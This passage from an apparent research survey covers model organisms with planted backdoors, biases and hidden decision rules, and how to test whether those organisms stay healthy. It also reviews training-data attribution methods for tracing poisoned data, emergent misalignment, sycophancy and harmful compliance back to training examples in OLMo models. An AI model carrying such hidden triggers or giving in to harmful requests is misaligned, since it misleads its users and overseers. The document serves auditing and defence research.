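Finetuning can also harm a model in ways unrelated to the planted behaviour. Wang and colleagues propose checking that an organism shows the behaviour when, and only when, the trigger is present, that it keeps the abilities of the model it came from, and that its output and activations look natural.

For abilities, they use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, in which a language model grades chat answers. To measure how natural the reasoning is, they show a judge worked answers to mathematics problems from both the organism and the original model, then ask which model wrote a new one. If the judge is right with probability d, the score is

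min( 2(1 − d), 1 )

The score is 1 when the judge can only guess (d = 0.5) and 0 when the judge is always right. For activations, the score is 1 minus the share of relevant tokens from the Activation Difference Lens.

Judged this way, many released organisms are damaged. Wang and colleagues tested 80 of Pando's models, which follow secret decision rules, and found that their chat quality averaged 86% of the original model's. The reasoning score was 47%, which means the judge picked the right model about 77% of the time. Among the Lottery's OLMo organisms, the three trained on transcripts mixed with chat data scored 3.8 to 4.2 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.3 for ordinary OLMo. Wang and colleagues also cite Arcadia Alignment's earlier *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (June 2026) for the finding that many released organisms follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences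 than the models they came from.

Damage to a model can distort a comparison between black-box and white-box tools. One of Pando's models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", and it gave no reasons when Wang and colleagues asked for them. If an auditor learns nothing by questioning such a model, that doesn't show that questioning works badly on capable models.

Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over supervised finetuning. They compared the two by planting three biases in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. Among models that had learned their bias well enough, those trained with supervised finetuning kept 74–89% of the original model's accuracy on general medical questions, and those trained with DPO kept 88–99%. Their version of DPO added a term that directly rewards the chosen answer, as supervised finetuning does. Without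 that term, the age bias appeared in 17% of test cases on average, instead of 63%.

They also recommend *merging* the organism with the original model by averaging their weights:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_organism

Setting q = 1 gives the organism, and q = 0 gives the original model. For one model with an age bias, reducing q to 0.8 left the rate of biased answers about the same, while q = 0.6 weakened the bias too much. As q fell, accuracy on general medical questions recovered from 82% to 97% of the original model's. Most of the improvement across the three biases came from DPO rather than merging, which raised the average validation score from 0.958 to 0.970 for the age bias and by at most 0.005 for the other two.

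They advise against mixing in other data, while Minder and colleagues recommend it. Adding chat data made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the organisms picked up the style of the added data. One set of chat data raised the share of reasoning written as bullet points from 1.5% to 11.1%. The activations of these medical models showed almost no trace before mixing, so there was little for it to remove. Mixing might still be worth the less natural reasoning in an organism with a strong trace.

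Other researchers now run similar checks. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports tests of preference coherence and ability after each stage of training. Training on documents and demonstrations made preferences less coherent, reinforcement learning did little further harm, and abilities stayed almost intact. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies models that deliberately miss difficult security flaws. It tests whether they still find the easy ones, along with their general abilities and preference coherence.

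### When healthier models were easier to read

Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens tended to reveal more about the behaviour of more realistic organisms, although realism might be expected to make behaviour harder to detect. Among 19 of the Lottery's OLMo organisms, the rank correlation between MMLU score and how much the lens revealed was +0.76. The correlations for chat quality and natural reasoning were +0.61 and +0.58.

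These correlations apply only to the logit lens without a reference model. With a reference model, the correlation with MMLU was +0.16, and for activation oracles it was slightly negative. Most of the effect also reflects one difference in training method. Organisms trained with DPO kept more of their abilities than those trained with supervised finetuning and scored higher on the logit lens, so ability may not be the cause. The differences are also small in absolute terms. In the original measurements by Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens without a reference model put less than 0.1% of its probability on relevant words in every OLMo organism in the main analysis. An auditor who didn't already know the quirk might not notice such a weak signal.

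Pando offers a better-controlled comparison. Auditors did better on the more capable of its 80 original models because those models tended to have simpler decision rules, which are easier to guess and do less harm to a model's abilities when planted. An agent that saw only ten of the model's decisions and no tool output also did better on the more capable models, though their general abilities could not have helped it. Once Wang and colleagues adjusted for the differences between rules, the correlation disappeared. Those differences can't explain why the logit lens gained most on the models that recovered most after DPO retraining, because that test compares each rule with itself. For one model, predictions based on the lens's output rose from 56% to 76% correct.

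Among medical models with a race bias, the Jacobian lens showed more relevant words in those that had kept more of their medical accuracy (+0.49). Among those with a gender bias, it showed fewer in models with better chat quality (−0.40). How easily an auditor found a bias by questioning a model depended largely on whether the model's answers mentioned it. The patient's race appeared as a reason in 79% of biased answers, but the patient's age appeared in only 9%. Race was the easiest bias to find and age the hardest.

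Realism and difficulty are therefore separate properties, and test designers need to specify which one they want. A commenter on the forum post *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case organisms, which set an upper limit on how hard a problem could be and don't have to be realistic, from organisms that imitate a real case, which have to behave like it but may be easy to audit. The integrated models in the Lottery are closer to ordinary training and also mostly harder to read, but a model can be closer to ordinary training without being harder to read.

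### What a score on one recipe supports

A success on one organism shows that a tool can recover that behaviour, planted in that way, in that base model. It does not give the tool's success rate on the behaviour in general. More audits of the same organism don't help much either, as the standard error for a tool's average success rate shows. With k recipes and n audits of each, it is

√( σ_r²/k + σ_a²/(kn) )

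where σ_r is the spread between recipes and σ_a the spread between audits of the same model. Suppose success rates vary between recipes with a standard deviation of 25 points, and single audits with one of 50. After 240 audits of one recipe, the standard error is about 25 points, although a calculation that ignored the differences between recipes would put it at 3. Spreading the same 240 audits over six recipes reduces it to about 11.

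Rankings of tools need the same caution, because a tool can rank first on one training recipe by detecting a trace that another recipe doesn't leave. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on several quirks, training methods and base models, with matched and published expression rates as a minimum standard. They also suggest including students of DPO-trained teachers as a hard case that takes few resources to build, since these were at least as difficult as integrated organisms and don't require a public training pipeline.

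Even a good average over many recipes applies only to behaviours planted in similar ways. The Lottery used models with about 1 billion parameters and harmless quirks, and its integrated recipe changed only the DPO stage. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours from earlier stages to be harder to detect, but they have not tested this. A tool's failures can be informative even on a single recipe. If a tool misses a quirk that a healthy model shows in three quarters of relevant answers, an auditor can't treat a null result from that tool as evidence that a model has no hidden behaviours.

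## Tracing planted behaviour back to training examples

After an auditor finds a behaviour, training-data attribution can suggest which examples caused it. It estimates the effect of retraining the model without each example in turn. Measuring this effect directly would take 6,000 runs for a set of 6,000 examples. To test the estimates, researchers usually finetune a model on data to which they have added bad examples.

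### The influence function

Most attribution methods derive from the influence function, which comes from statistics. For a behaviour measure φ and a training example z, it is

I(z) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's trained weights and ℓ(z, θ) is its loss on z. The gradients ∇φ and ∇ℓ give the directions in which small weight changes raise φ and ℓ fastest. H is the Hessian of the average training loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

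*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by letting z count slightly more in training, by an amount ε. At the end of training the average loss is at a minimum, so its gradient is zero. Counting z more adds ε∇ℓ to that gradient, and the weights shift by Δ until the gradient is zero again, which happens when HΔ + ε∇ℓ = 0. The shift is therefore Δ = −εH⁻¹∇ℓ, and multiplying it by ∇φ gives the change in behaviour. Deleting z from a set of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n.

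The inverse Hessian converts one example's pull on the weights into the distance they move. If the loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the same pull moves the weights 100 times as far in the second direction, because moving that way raises the loss on the rest of the data more slowly.

For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which is too many to compute or invert. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately and approximates its part of H by combining two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, it only has to compute and invert two matrices of that size instead of one with 280 trillion entries. It then corrects the estimated curvatures with another pass over the data.

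The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that this is rarely the case for neural networks. The derivation also handles examples one at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of a group.

Another difficulty is that φ must have a gradient, but an expression rate has none because it only counts answers. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, solve this by sampling ten answers to each test question and having a language model score them. They subtract the question's average score from each answer's score and weight that answer's gradient by the result. Good and bad answers then count in opposite directions, and whatever they have in common, such as being in English, largely cancels out.

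### Cheaper ways to rank examples

| Method | What it compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function with EK-FAC | Gradients of the example and the behaviour, adjusted for curvature | A backward pass per example and a curvature estimate |
| Gradient similarity | The same gradients, without the curvature | A backward pass per example |
| Activation similarity | Activations on the example and on a sample of the behaviour | A forward pass per example |
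| Concept Influence | The example's gradient and the gradient of a concept's activation | As for influence functions, plus a vector for the concept |
| Vector Filter | The example's activation and the concept vector | A forward pass per example and the vector |
| LLM judge or classifier | The example's text and a description of the behaviour | A second model, but no access to the audited one |

A backward pass takes more compute than a forward pass, and estimating curvature can take even more. Kowal and colleagues timed four methods on 1,000 examples. Influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the inverse Hessian, and Vector Filter took 57 seconds. A judge has to read each example only once, however many models train on it, but it gives the same ranking for all of them.

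### Three ways to score a method

*Precision* is the share of a method's top k examples that the researchers planted. AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) summarises precision over all values of k. It is 1 if all the planted examples rank above all the others, and for a random ranking it is about equal to the share of the data that was planted.

The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) tests predictions about retraining. The tester retrains the model on many random subsets S₁, S₂, … of the data and computes

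LDS = rank correlation over j between Σ_{z in S_j} I(z) and b(A(S_j))

The first quantity is the sum of the method's scores for the examples in the subset, and the second is the behaviour measured after training on that subset. An LDS of 1 means that the method ranked all the retrained models correctly.

A *removal test* is a retraining test in which the suspected data are the method's top-ranked examples. It comes closest of the three to checking a cause claim.

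A method can have perfect precision and still misjudge how much each training example affects the behaviour. In a made-up case, 100 of 1,000 training examples flatter the user. The model flatters in 40% of its answers after training on all the data and in 1% after training without those 100. Ten blatant examples each add 3 percentage points to the flattery rate, and the other 90 each add 0.1 points. One method ranks all 100 at the top, but puts the blatant ones in places 91 to 100. Its precision is 100% at every cutoff up to 100, yet deleting its top 50 lowers the rate by only 5 points, to 35%. Another method's top 50 contains the ten blatant examples and 40 harmless ones. Its precision at that cutoff is only 20%, but deleting those 50 lowers the rate to 10%.

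### Finding unsafe examples in ordinary data

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid 66 to 97 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, using three sources of unsafe data. They then finetuned models on the mixtures and ranked the examples by similarity to held-out unsafe ones. A harder version added 66 to 121 refusals of unsafe requests, which resemble the unsafe examples but are harmless.

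The baselines included WildGuard, a classifier that flags harmful requests and answers. LESS is gradient similarity with a correction taken from the Adam optimizer. The table gives averages over the three sources for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column covers the version without refusals. It shows the share of test answers that a judge gave the worst safety score after the model was retrained without the method's top 30 examples.

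| Method | AUPRC | AUPRC with refusals added | Unsafe answers after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 | 61% |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 | 57% |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 | 50% |

The rate was 62% before any removal and 50% for a model trained without unsafe data. Activation similarity was nearly perfect at finding the unsafe examples, but deleting the 30 examples it ranked highest barely changed the rate. LESS found the unsafe examples less reliably, yet deleting its top 30 lowered the rate as much as leaving out all the unsafe data.

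The individual rates are rough, because they average five rounds of answers rather than several training runs and because the test sets may have been small. All the rates are multiples of 1/50 or 1/150, which would fit sets of 10 or 30 prompts. For one data source, deleting the 30 examples that activation similarity ranked highest raised the unsafe rate from 60% to 74%. But of the four methods that Jiao and colleagues retrained with, LESS gave the lowest rate in all nine combinations of model and data source, so its lead is probably not due to chance.

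They found a similar gap with false facts. They changed half of the training examples about 20 entities, for instance replacing "Microsoft" with "Google", and kept the questions that a model trained on this data consistently answered with the false fact. On Llama 3.1 8B, gradient similarity and activation similarity each ranked about 63% of the examples supporting the false fact in their top 50. After they removed the top ten examples for each entity and retrained, the model still gave the false answer 1% of the time when they ranked examples by gradient similarity and 20% of the time when they used activation similarity.

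All of these rankings used held-out examples from the same source as the planted data, which an auditor would not normally have. When Jiao and colleagues used the model's own unsafe answers instead, the average precision of gradient methods dropped sharply. For LESS on a small Pythia model, AUPRC on one source fell from 1.000 to 0.002. The weighting used by Paulo and colleagues may avoid this because it contrasts bad answers with good ones.

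Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report much higher scores for *representation gradient tracing* in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*. The method represents each example with two vectors from one layer: the activation at the last token of the prompt, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the answer. It then ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their vectors and those of a bad answer. The gradient has only as many entries as the activation vector, so the method needs little compute. It took about 22 minutes on Llama 2 7B, compared with 20 hours for influence functions.

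| Planted data | Representation gradient tracing, AUPRC | Best of six baselines |
|---|---|---|
| 250 harmful examples among 4,750 clean ones | 0.997–1.000 | 0.59–0.73 |
| 5,000 examples, 5% with a backdoor | 1.000 | 0.05–0.11 |
| 100 false facts among 900 clean examples | 0.93–1.00 | 0.54–0.75 |

The ranges cover three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The baselines were all influence functions or other gradient methods; none was a text classifier or keyword search. The backdoor was a prefix, "TY", that appeared in every poisoned prompt and every test prompt, so a keyword search would probably have found the poisoned examples too. Li and colleagues did not retrain after removing the examples they found, so their results only measure detection. The *DATE-LM* results show that good detection doesn't guarantee a large effect from removing the examples and retraining.

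### Why gradients can miss the evidence

Attribution methods can give planted examples low scores because the model has learned them well. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so that only the planted documents could have taught it the answers. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of those documents found by two gradient methods fell from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC and from about 90% to below 10% for TRAK. Keyword search did well throughout because the made-up names appeared in both the documents and the questions.

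Yu and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. Standard methods average over all the tokens in a document, although only a few of them state the fact. And if the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the usual loss is

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log[p / (1 − p)])

Once the model predicts the key token with a probability of 0.99, the factor 1 − p multiplies that token's gradient by only 0.01. Yu and colleagues dropped this factor and averaged only the highest token scores in each document. With these two changes, the share of documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. The changes also helped in a removal test on real facts. Deleting EK-FAC's top-ranked examples lowered accuracy by 30% before the changes and by 46% after both.

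### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

Standard influence functions can also favour examples that merely share an answer's subject. When Kowal and colleagues used them to trace a model's answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy, the top themes included legal terms and tax relief. Their own method, Concept Influence, replaces ∇φ with the gradient of the model's activation along a vector v that represents a concept, in this case "evil". Its top themes for the same answer included conspiracy theories and criminality.

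Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four finetuning sets, each half benign and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to mathematics problems. They retrained Qwen2.5-7B after removing the highest- or lowest-ranked examples and had a judge score how evil its answers were. Concept Influence beat standard influence functions on all four sets. On the set with insecure code, the evil score rose from about 1% when training on everything to around 10% when training on a highly ranked subset.

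The other two methods in the comparison approximate Concept Influence. Vector Filter scores an example by v·a, where a is the activation on the training answer. Projection Difference uses v·(a − a′), where a′ is the activation on the answer the model would have given before finetuning. This second method takes longer because the model has to generate that answer, but it doesn't raise an example's score for behaviour the model already shows.

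Both methods worked well when the bad data were close in subject to the behaviour, and Projection Difference was the best method for sycophancy on two of the four sets. But Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes, presumably because the model doesn't represent a wrong sum as evil, even if training on many of them makes it act that way.

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a dataset of real conversations with nothing planted in it. Finetuning on all of it raised a base model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Finetuning on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may be partly due to training on less data, since evil scores rose with the amount of data. Tests of attribution on OLMo's own behaviours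 go further in studying behaviour that nobody planted.

### When every example is bad

Paulo and colleagues removed the need for detection by finetuning OLMo 3 7B only on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Because every example was bad, any ranking of them has perfect precision, and only retraining can show whether one method is better than another. They studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on bad data about one subject also gives harmful answers about others. To measure it, they asked 44 general questions ten times each and counted the answers that a judge scored below 3 on a scale from 0 to 9. For each filter, they trained 12 models, combining four random initialisations with three data orders.

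| 20% of examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | almost no change |
| Most influential by EK-FAC | about 40% |
| Least influential by EK-FAC | almost 55% |
| Most harmful by WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful by WildGuard | about 47% |

EK-FAC's ranking is therefore informative about the effects of training on the examples, and plain gradient similarity did nearly as well. The ranking was informative throughout. When the researchers trained on one tenth of the data at a time, the most influential tenth produced about 20 points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential tenth produced about 20 points less.

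But removing the top fifth, 1,180 examples, left about eight ninths of the misalignment, so an auditor who blamed it on those examples would be mostly wrong. The data are highly redundant, since a random 5% produced slightly more misalignment than the full set.

Paulo and colleagues also ran the test on an even mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. Removing the fifth of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top fifth, even though EK-FAC's contained fewer bad examples.

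It is only partly clear why some examples are more influential than others. One of the most influential tells a paralegal who wants to become a programmer to get a certificate in typewriting. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. An LLM judge rated the examples on wrongness, overconfidence and three other properties. The first two correlated moderately with influence, but filtering by the judge's ratings changed the model less than filtering by EK-FAC. An example's influence may partly depend on how strongly it teaches the bad advice itself. A model trained only on the least influential fifth of the examples gave bad career advice a little under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model trained on the full set.

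The rankings also depend on the model. Scores from different seeds of the same model had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from different models mostly had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 for a similar set of bad advice about cars, and some correlations were negative for career and education advice. Filtering generally worked best with the model's own scores. A claim that certain examples caused a behaviour in one model therefore needs retesting before anyone applies it to another model trained on the same data.

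### Methods that outsiders can run

The software behind this study is open. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, describe a library from the research group EleutherAI that runs EK-FAC, gradient similarity and several newer methods. It includes the first open implementations of three of them:

- MAGIC does without the Hessian. It saves the state of training as it goes, then works backwards through every update to calculate how each example affected the behaviour.
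- SOURCE approximates the same calculation by dividing the run into a few segments.
- TrackStar is an influence function that compresses gradients so that it can handle large datasets.

Quirke and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared each method's predictions for 50 test passages with the results of 400 retraining runs.

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
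| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

MAGIC predicted the effects of retraining almost perfectly, while the methods that use only the final model predicted them weakly. *From Reweighting to Rewriting (2026)* also cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded poorly to the effects of filtering. Paulo and colleagues found that EK-FAC can still be useful for choosing what to delete. Random subsets contain similar shares of influential examples, so predicting the small differences between them may be harder than predicting the effect of removing the most influential fifth.

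MAGIC is accurate, but it needs the intermediate states of training, so with an open-weight model such as Llama, an auditor can use it only on finetuning they run themselves. Quirke and colleagues finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA on 130 million tokens, then used MAGIC to find the tokens that taught it about biosecurity. Retraining without the top-ranked 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10%.

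For methods that need only the final model, gradients have been collected from models with up to 12 billion parameters, using up to 16 A100 GPUs and 10 million tokens. Ten million tokens is enough for many finetuning sets but far less than a pretraining corpus. *dattri-LLM (2026)* describes a second open library for language models.

Having many methods also makes it easier for an auditor to mislead, by running several and reporting only the ranking that supports a preferred explanation. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises this risk. One safeguard is to record the method, the number of examples to remove and the expected change in behaviour before computing any scores, and then to retrain without those examples.

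## Tracing OLMo's own behaviours to its post-training data

Most tests of attribution methods use data that the researchers contaminated themselves. Because Ai2 publishes OLMo's post-training data and the checkpoints between stages, outsiders can also test the methods on behaviours that nobody planted. They compare the checkpoints before and after a stage to find a new behaviour, rank that stage's training examples, remove the highest-ranked ones and run the stage again. Two studies did this in 2026, with seemingly contradictory results. One reduced a harmful behaviour by almost two thirds by deleting 8% of the data. The other deleted up to 25% of its data, but for six of seven behaviours this mostly worked no better than deleting examples at random.

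### Harmful requests with formatting instructions

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri describe the successful case in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire. After supervised finetuning (SFT), OLMo 2 7B refuses many harmful requests. After the next stage, DPO, it still refuses these requests when they appear alone, but it often complies if the user adds a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. For one request, the DPO model never complied without a word limit but complied 95% of the time with one. The SFT model refused in both cases.

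To measure the behaviour, they took 120 such prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and had GPT-5-mini judge 100 answers to each. The rate of harmful answers rose sharply from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint, and it rose more in the larger OLMo 2 32B.

The attribution method needs clear examples of what DPO changed. Xiao and Aranguri had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests, added formatting instructions, and tested both checkpoints with and without them. They kept the 150 requests for which only the DPO model, and only with the instruction, gave any harmful answers. From these they computed a *behaviour vector*:

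b = average over i of [ a(p_i, DPO answer) − a(p_i, SFT answer) ]

Here a(p, r) is the SFT model's average activation in layer 20 when it reads prompt p followed by response r. Both answers go through the same model, so the difference reflects their text and not the change in weights. To check b, the researchers added it to the SFT model's activations while the model wrote. The model then complied with many more harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but hardly any more of those without one, so b had captured this behaviour and not a general willingness to do harm.

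For a DPO pair with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the *datapoint vector* is

d = a(p, y⁺) − a(p, y⁻)

and the pair's score is the cosine similarity b·d / (‖b‖‖d‖). A positive score means that training on the pair should push the model towards the behaviour, and a negative score means that it should push the model away.

The scores ran from −0.63 to 0.59. In each of the five highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response went along with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one declined. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen response declined and the rejected one went along, so the dataset contained training examples both for and against refusing. The way Ai2 built the dataset may explain the pairs that favoured compliance. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and the answer that GPT-4o graded highest became the chosen response. GPT-4o may have graded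 refusals lower because they don't follow the user's instructions.

### Retraining OLMo 2 on edited data

The DPO set contains about 378,000 pairs. For each edit, Xiao and Aranguri reran the DPO stage from the SFT checkpoint and compared the resulting model with one retrained on the unedited set.

| Edit | Fall in the harmful response rate | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
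| Swap the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% | The same, and a small loss on a mathematics test |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 source models | 84% | No significant change on the mathematics test |

These are relative reductions. If a model gave harmful answers 40% of the time, a 63% reduction would lower that rate to about 15%.

Only the first edit measures what the top-ranked pairs contributed. Swapping the labels removes those pairs' effect and also trains the model to refuse, so a larger reduction is expected. Dropping four source models affects far more data. If all 20 models appeared equally often, four would appear in about 37% of the pairs, or roughly 140,000. Each ranking method also selected a different four models. The most effective set came from a variant that compared each pair with the 150 requests one at a time instead of with their average.

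The researchers compared their behaviour-vector ranking with two others. One used GPT-5-mini to score how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one, and the other used LESS, a gradient method, adapted to DPO. The behaviour-vector ranking gave the largest reduction when they removed 30,000 pairs, but both of the others gave larger reductions for the smallest edit. An auditor who wants to identify a few thousand responsible pairs may therefore do better with one of the other two.

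Ranking the whole set cost about $30 with the behaviour vector, $320 with LESS and $500 with GPT-5-mini. The $30 excludes the cost of finding the 150 requests, which required generating and scoring 3.2 million answers (100 to each of 8,000 requests, from each of two checkpoints, with and without the formatting instruction). LESS used the same 150 requests, but the GPT-5-mini ranking didn't need them.

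### Seven behaviours in a small OLMo 3 finetune

Rosser and Lee (2026) also expected filtering to work, but reported the opposite in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They studied SFT instead of DPO. Repeating the full SFT stage many times would have been too expensive, so they made a "speed-run" version by training a rank-64 LoRA adapter on the midtrained OLMo 3 7B with about 25,000 examples, or 1% of the SFT data for the Think model.

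They chose seven behaviours that were more common after finetuning than before:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

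Each had a test of 100 questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring the answers.

Rosser and Lee ranked the 25,000 examples with four kinds of tool. A language model (Gemini 3 Flash) rated each example's influence. A linear probe, trained on synthetic answers that did or did not show the behaviour, scored each example's activations. An activation method based on Xiao and Aranguri's compared the shift that finetuning caused in the model's activations on each example with the shift on questions that bring out the behaviour. The fourth tool was EK-FAC, which approximates influence functions. Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of examples, and in a second round the top 25%, then retrained the model and compared the results with those from removing examples at random.

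Only refusal fell clearly. Removing 2,500 examples chosen by any of the methods did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. This is the most surprising result, because only about 0.2% of the documents, or around 50, contain "valid" along with a word like "feelings" or "concern". For presenting both sides, the researchers also removed increasing amounts of data in order of the judge's ranking. The behaviour declined, but removing data at random reduced it just as fast.

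The model retrained on data filtered with the probe cited ethical frameworks less often, but this was because the finetuning had not worked well. The model also scored like the midtrained model on every other behaviour.

The judge's instructions may have worsened some of its rankings. The judge had to ignore an example's topic, look for indirect signs such as deference or hedging, and score most standard answers zero. If fewer than a quarter of the examples scored above zero, part of the top 25% was chosen arbitrarily from examples tied at zero. The instructions can't explain why the other three methods also failed.

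Rosser and Lee also tried editing the training data instead of removing examples. Bold text is easy to find because double asterisks mark it, so they deleted all of them from the data. The retrained model used bold in as large a share of its answers as before.

### The planted control

To check that their tools worked, Rosser and Lee ran them on a planted behaviour. They finetuned a model on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations, which caused emergent misalignment. Finetuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not. They then used each method to remove 6,000 of the 12,000 examples. For the judge, they reused the main experiment's prompt and changed only the description of the behaviour.

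| Ranking method | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 163 | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe passed easily, and the activation method did well. EK-FAC did not clearly pass. Each rate comes from about 800 answers, so the difference between EK-FAC and random removal has a standard error of about 1.7 points, nearly as large as the difference itself. EK-FAC left fewer risky examples in the data than the activation method did, but the model trained on that data was twice as misaligned. Removing more of the bad examples does not guarantee a better result, as other removal tests on planted data had already shown.

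Three of the four tools could therefore find and remove the cause of a behaviour, at least when it lay in a separate half of the data, so broken tools are a poor explanation for the failures on OLMo's own behaviours.

### Behaviours that finetuning elicits

One explanation is that most of the behaviours were already in the model before finetuning. Finetuning *teaches* a behaviour if the model didn't have it before, and *elicits* it if the model already had it and only shows it more often afterwards. Removing the examples that demonstrate an elicited behaviour may have little effect, because the model didn't learn it from them.

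Rosser and Lee tested this by finetuning only on coding problems, and separately only on reasoning and science problems. All the behaviours except refusal still appeared, though bold text and validating feelings were weaker. Coding problems contain little about politics or ethics, so the model had probably learned how to answer such questions earlier. OLMo 3's midtraining data are a plausible source, because they include instruction data from Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 project, that also went into the SFT set.

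The midtrained model may only seem to lack these behaviours because it rarely acts as an assistant. It gave a usable assistant answer 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% for the speed-run model and 98% for the official one. When Rosser and Lee looked only at usable answers, or started the model's reasoning with "Okay," to help it answer as an assistant, the gap between the midtrained and finetuned models shrank for nearly every behaviour and sometimes disappeared. The gap remained substantial for bold text, validating feelings and refusal.

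In another test, they cut off the official model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and had the midtrained model continue them. The midtrained model usually showed the behaviour too. The exceptions were validating feelings and refusing, so these two behaviours seem to have been learned in post-training.

If the behaviours came from midtraining, filtering should work better on a model that skipped it. To test this, the researchers started again from the checkpoint before midtraining, which needed four times as much finetuning to become a coherent assistant. Filtering worked somewhat better for the two behaviours they tried, especially for validating feelings when they removed 10% of the examples. But this model also ended up with mostly the same behaviours, so midtraining can't be their only source.

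Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give another example of a behaviour that traces back to an earlier training stage. DPO on OLMo 3's preference data made Llama 3.1 8B more willing to write a questionable kind of fan fiction. After they removed the relevant pairs, DPO still increased the behaviour somewhat. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data.

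Their experiments with bold text also help explain the asterisk result. DPO made the model use more bold, and leaving the bold tokens out of DPO training brought the rate back towards its level before DPO. Rosser and Lee, however, were trying to remove a habit that the model had at least partly acquired before SFT.

### Influence spread over the whole dataset

This explanation does not fit every failure. Validating feelings seems to be taught, yet filtering the SFT data did not reduce it. A new behaviour can still be hard to filter out if almost any large part of the data is enough to produce it.

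In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found such a case in OLMo 3's DPO stage. They asked models multiple-choice questions and objected when the models answered correctly. OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

They then applied Xiao and Aranguri's method to this behaviour. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs, out of about 260,000, did not reduce it, because training on a random subset of about 75,000 pairs was enough to produce the full effect. More than 70% of the data could therefore be removed without changing the behaviour.

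The data also contained no obvious examples of sycophantic agreement. Only 4% of the pairs were multi-turn conversations, and only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, none of which showed such agreement. Chosen responses endorsed the user's view slightly less often (5.9%) than rejected ones (6.4%).

Blank and colleagues traced the effect to the models that generated the responses. In about half of the dataset, Qwen3-32B generated every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B generated every rejected one. The larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the labels were reversed, so that the smaller model's responses became the chosen ones, the rate was 0.6%, well below its level before DPO. They also trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of models. The ratio between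 the sycophancy rates of the two models in each pair predicted the trained model's rate fairly well (R² = 0.76).

The increase therefore came from the data, but not from any small set of examples. As with other redundant causes, removing some of the pairs can't reveal the cause, because the remaining pairs still contain the same difference between the two writers.

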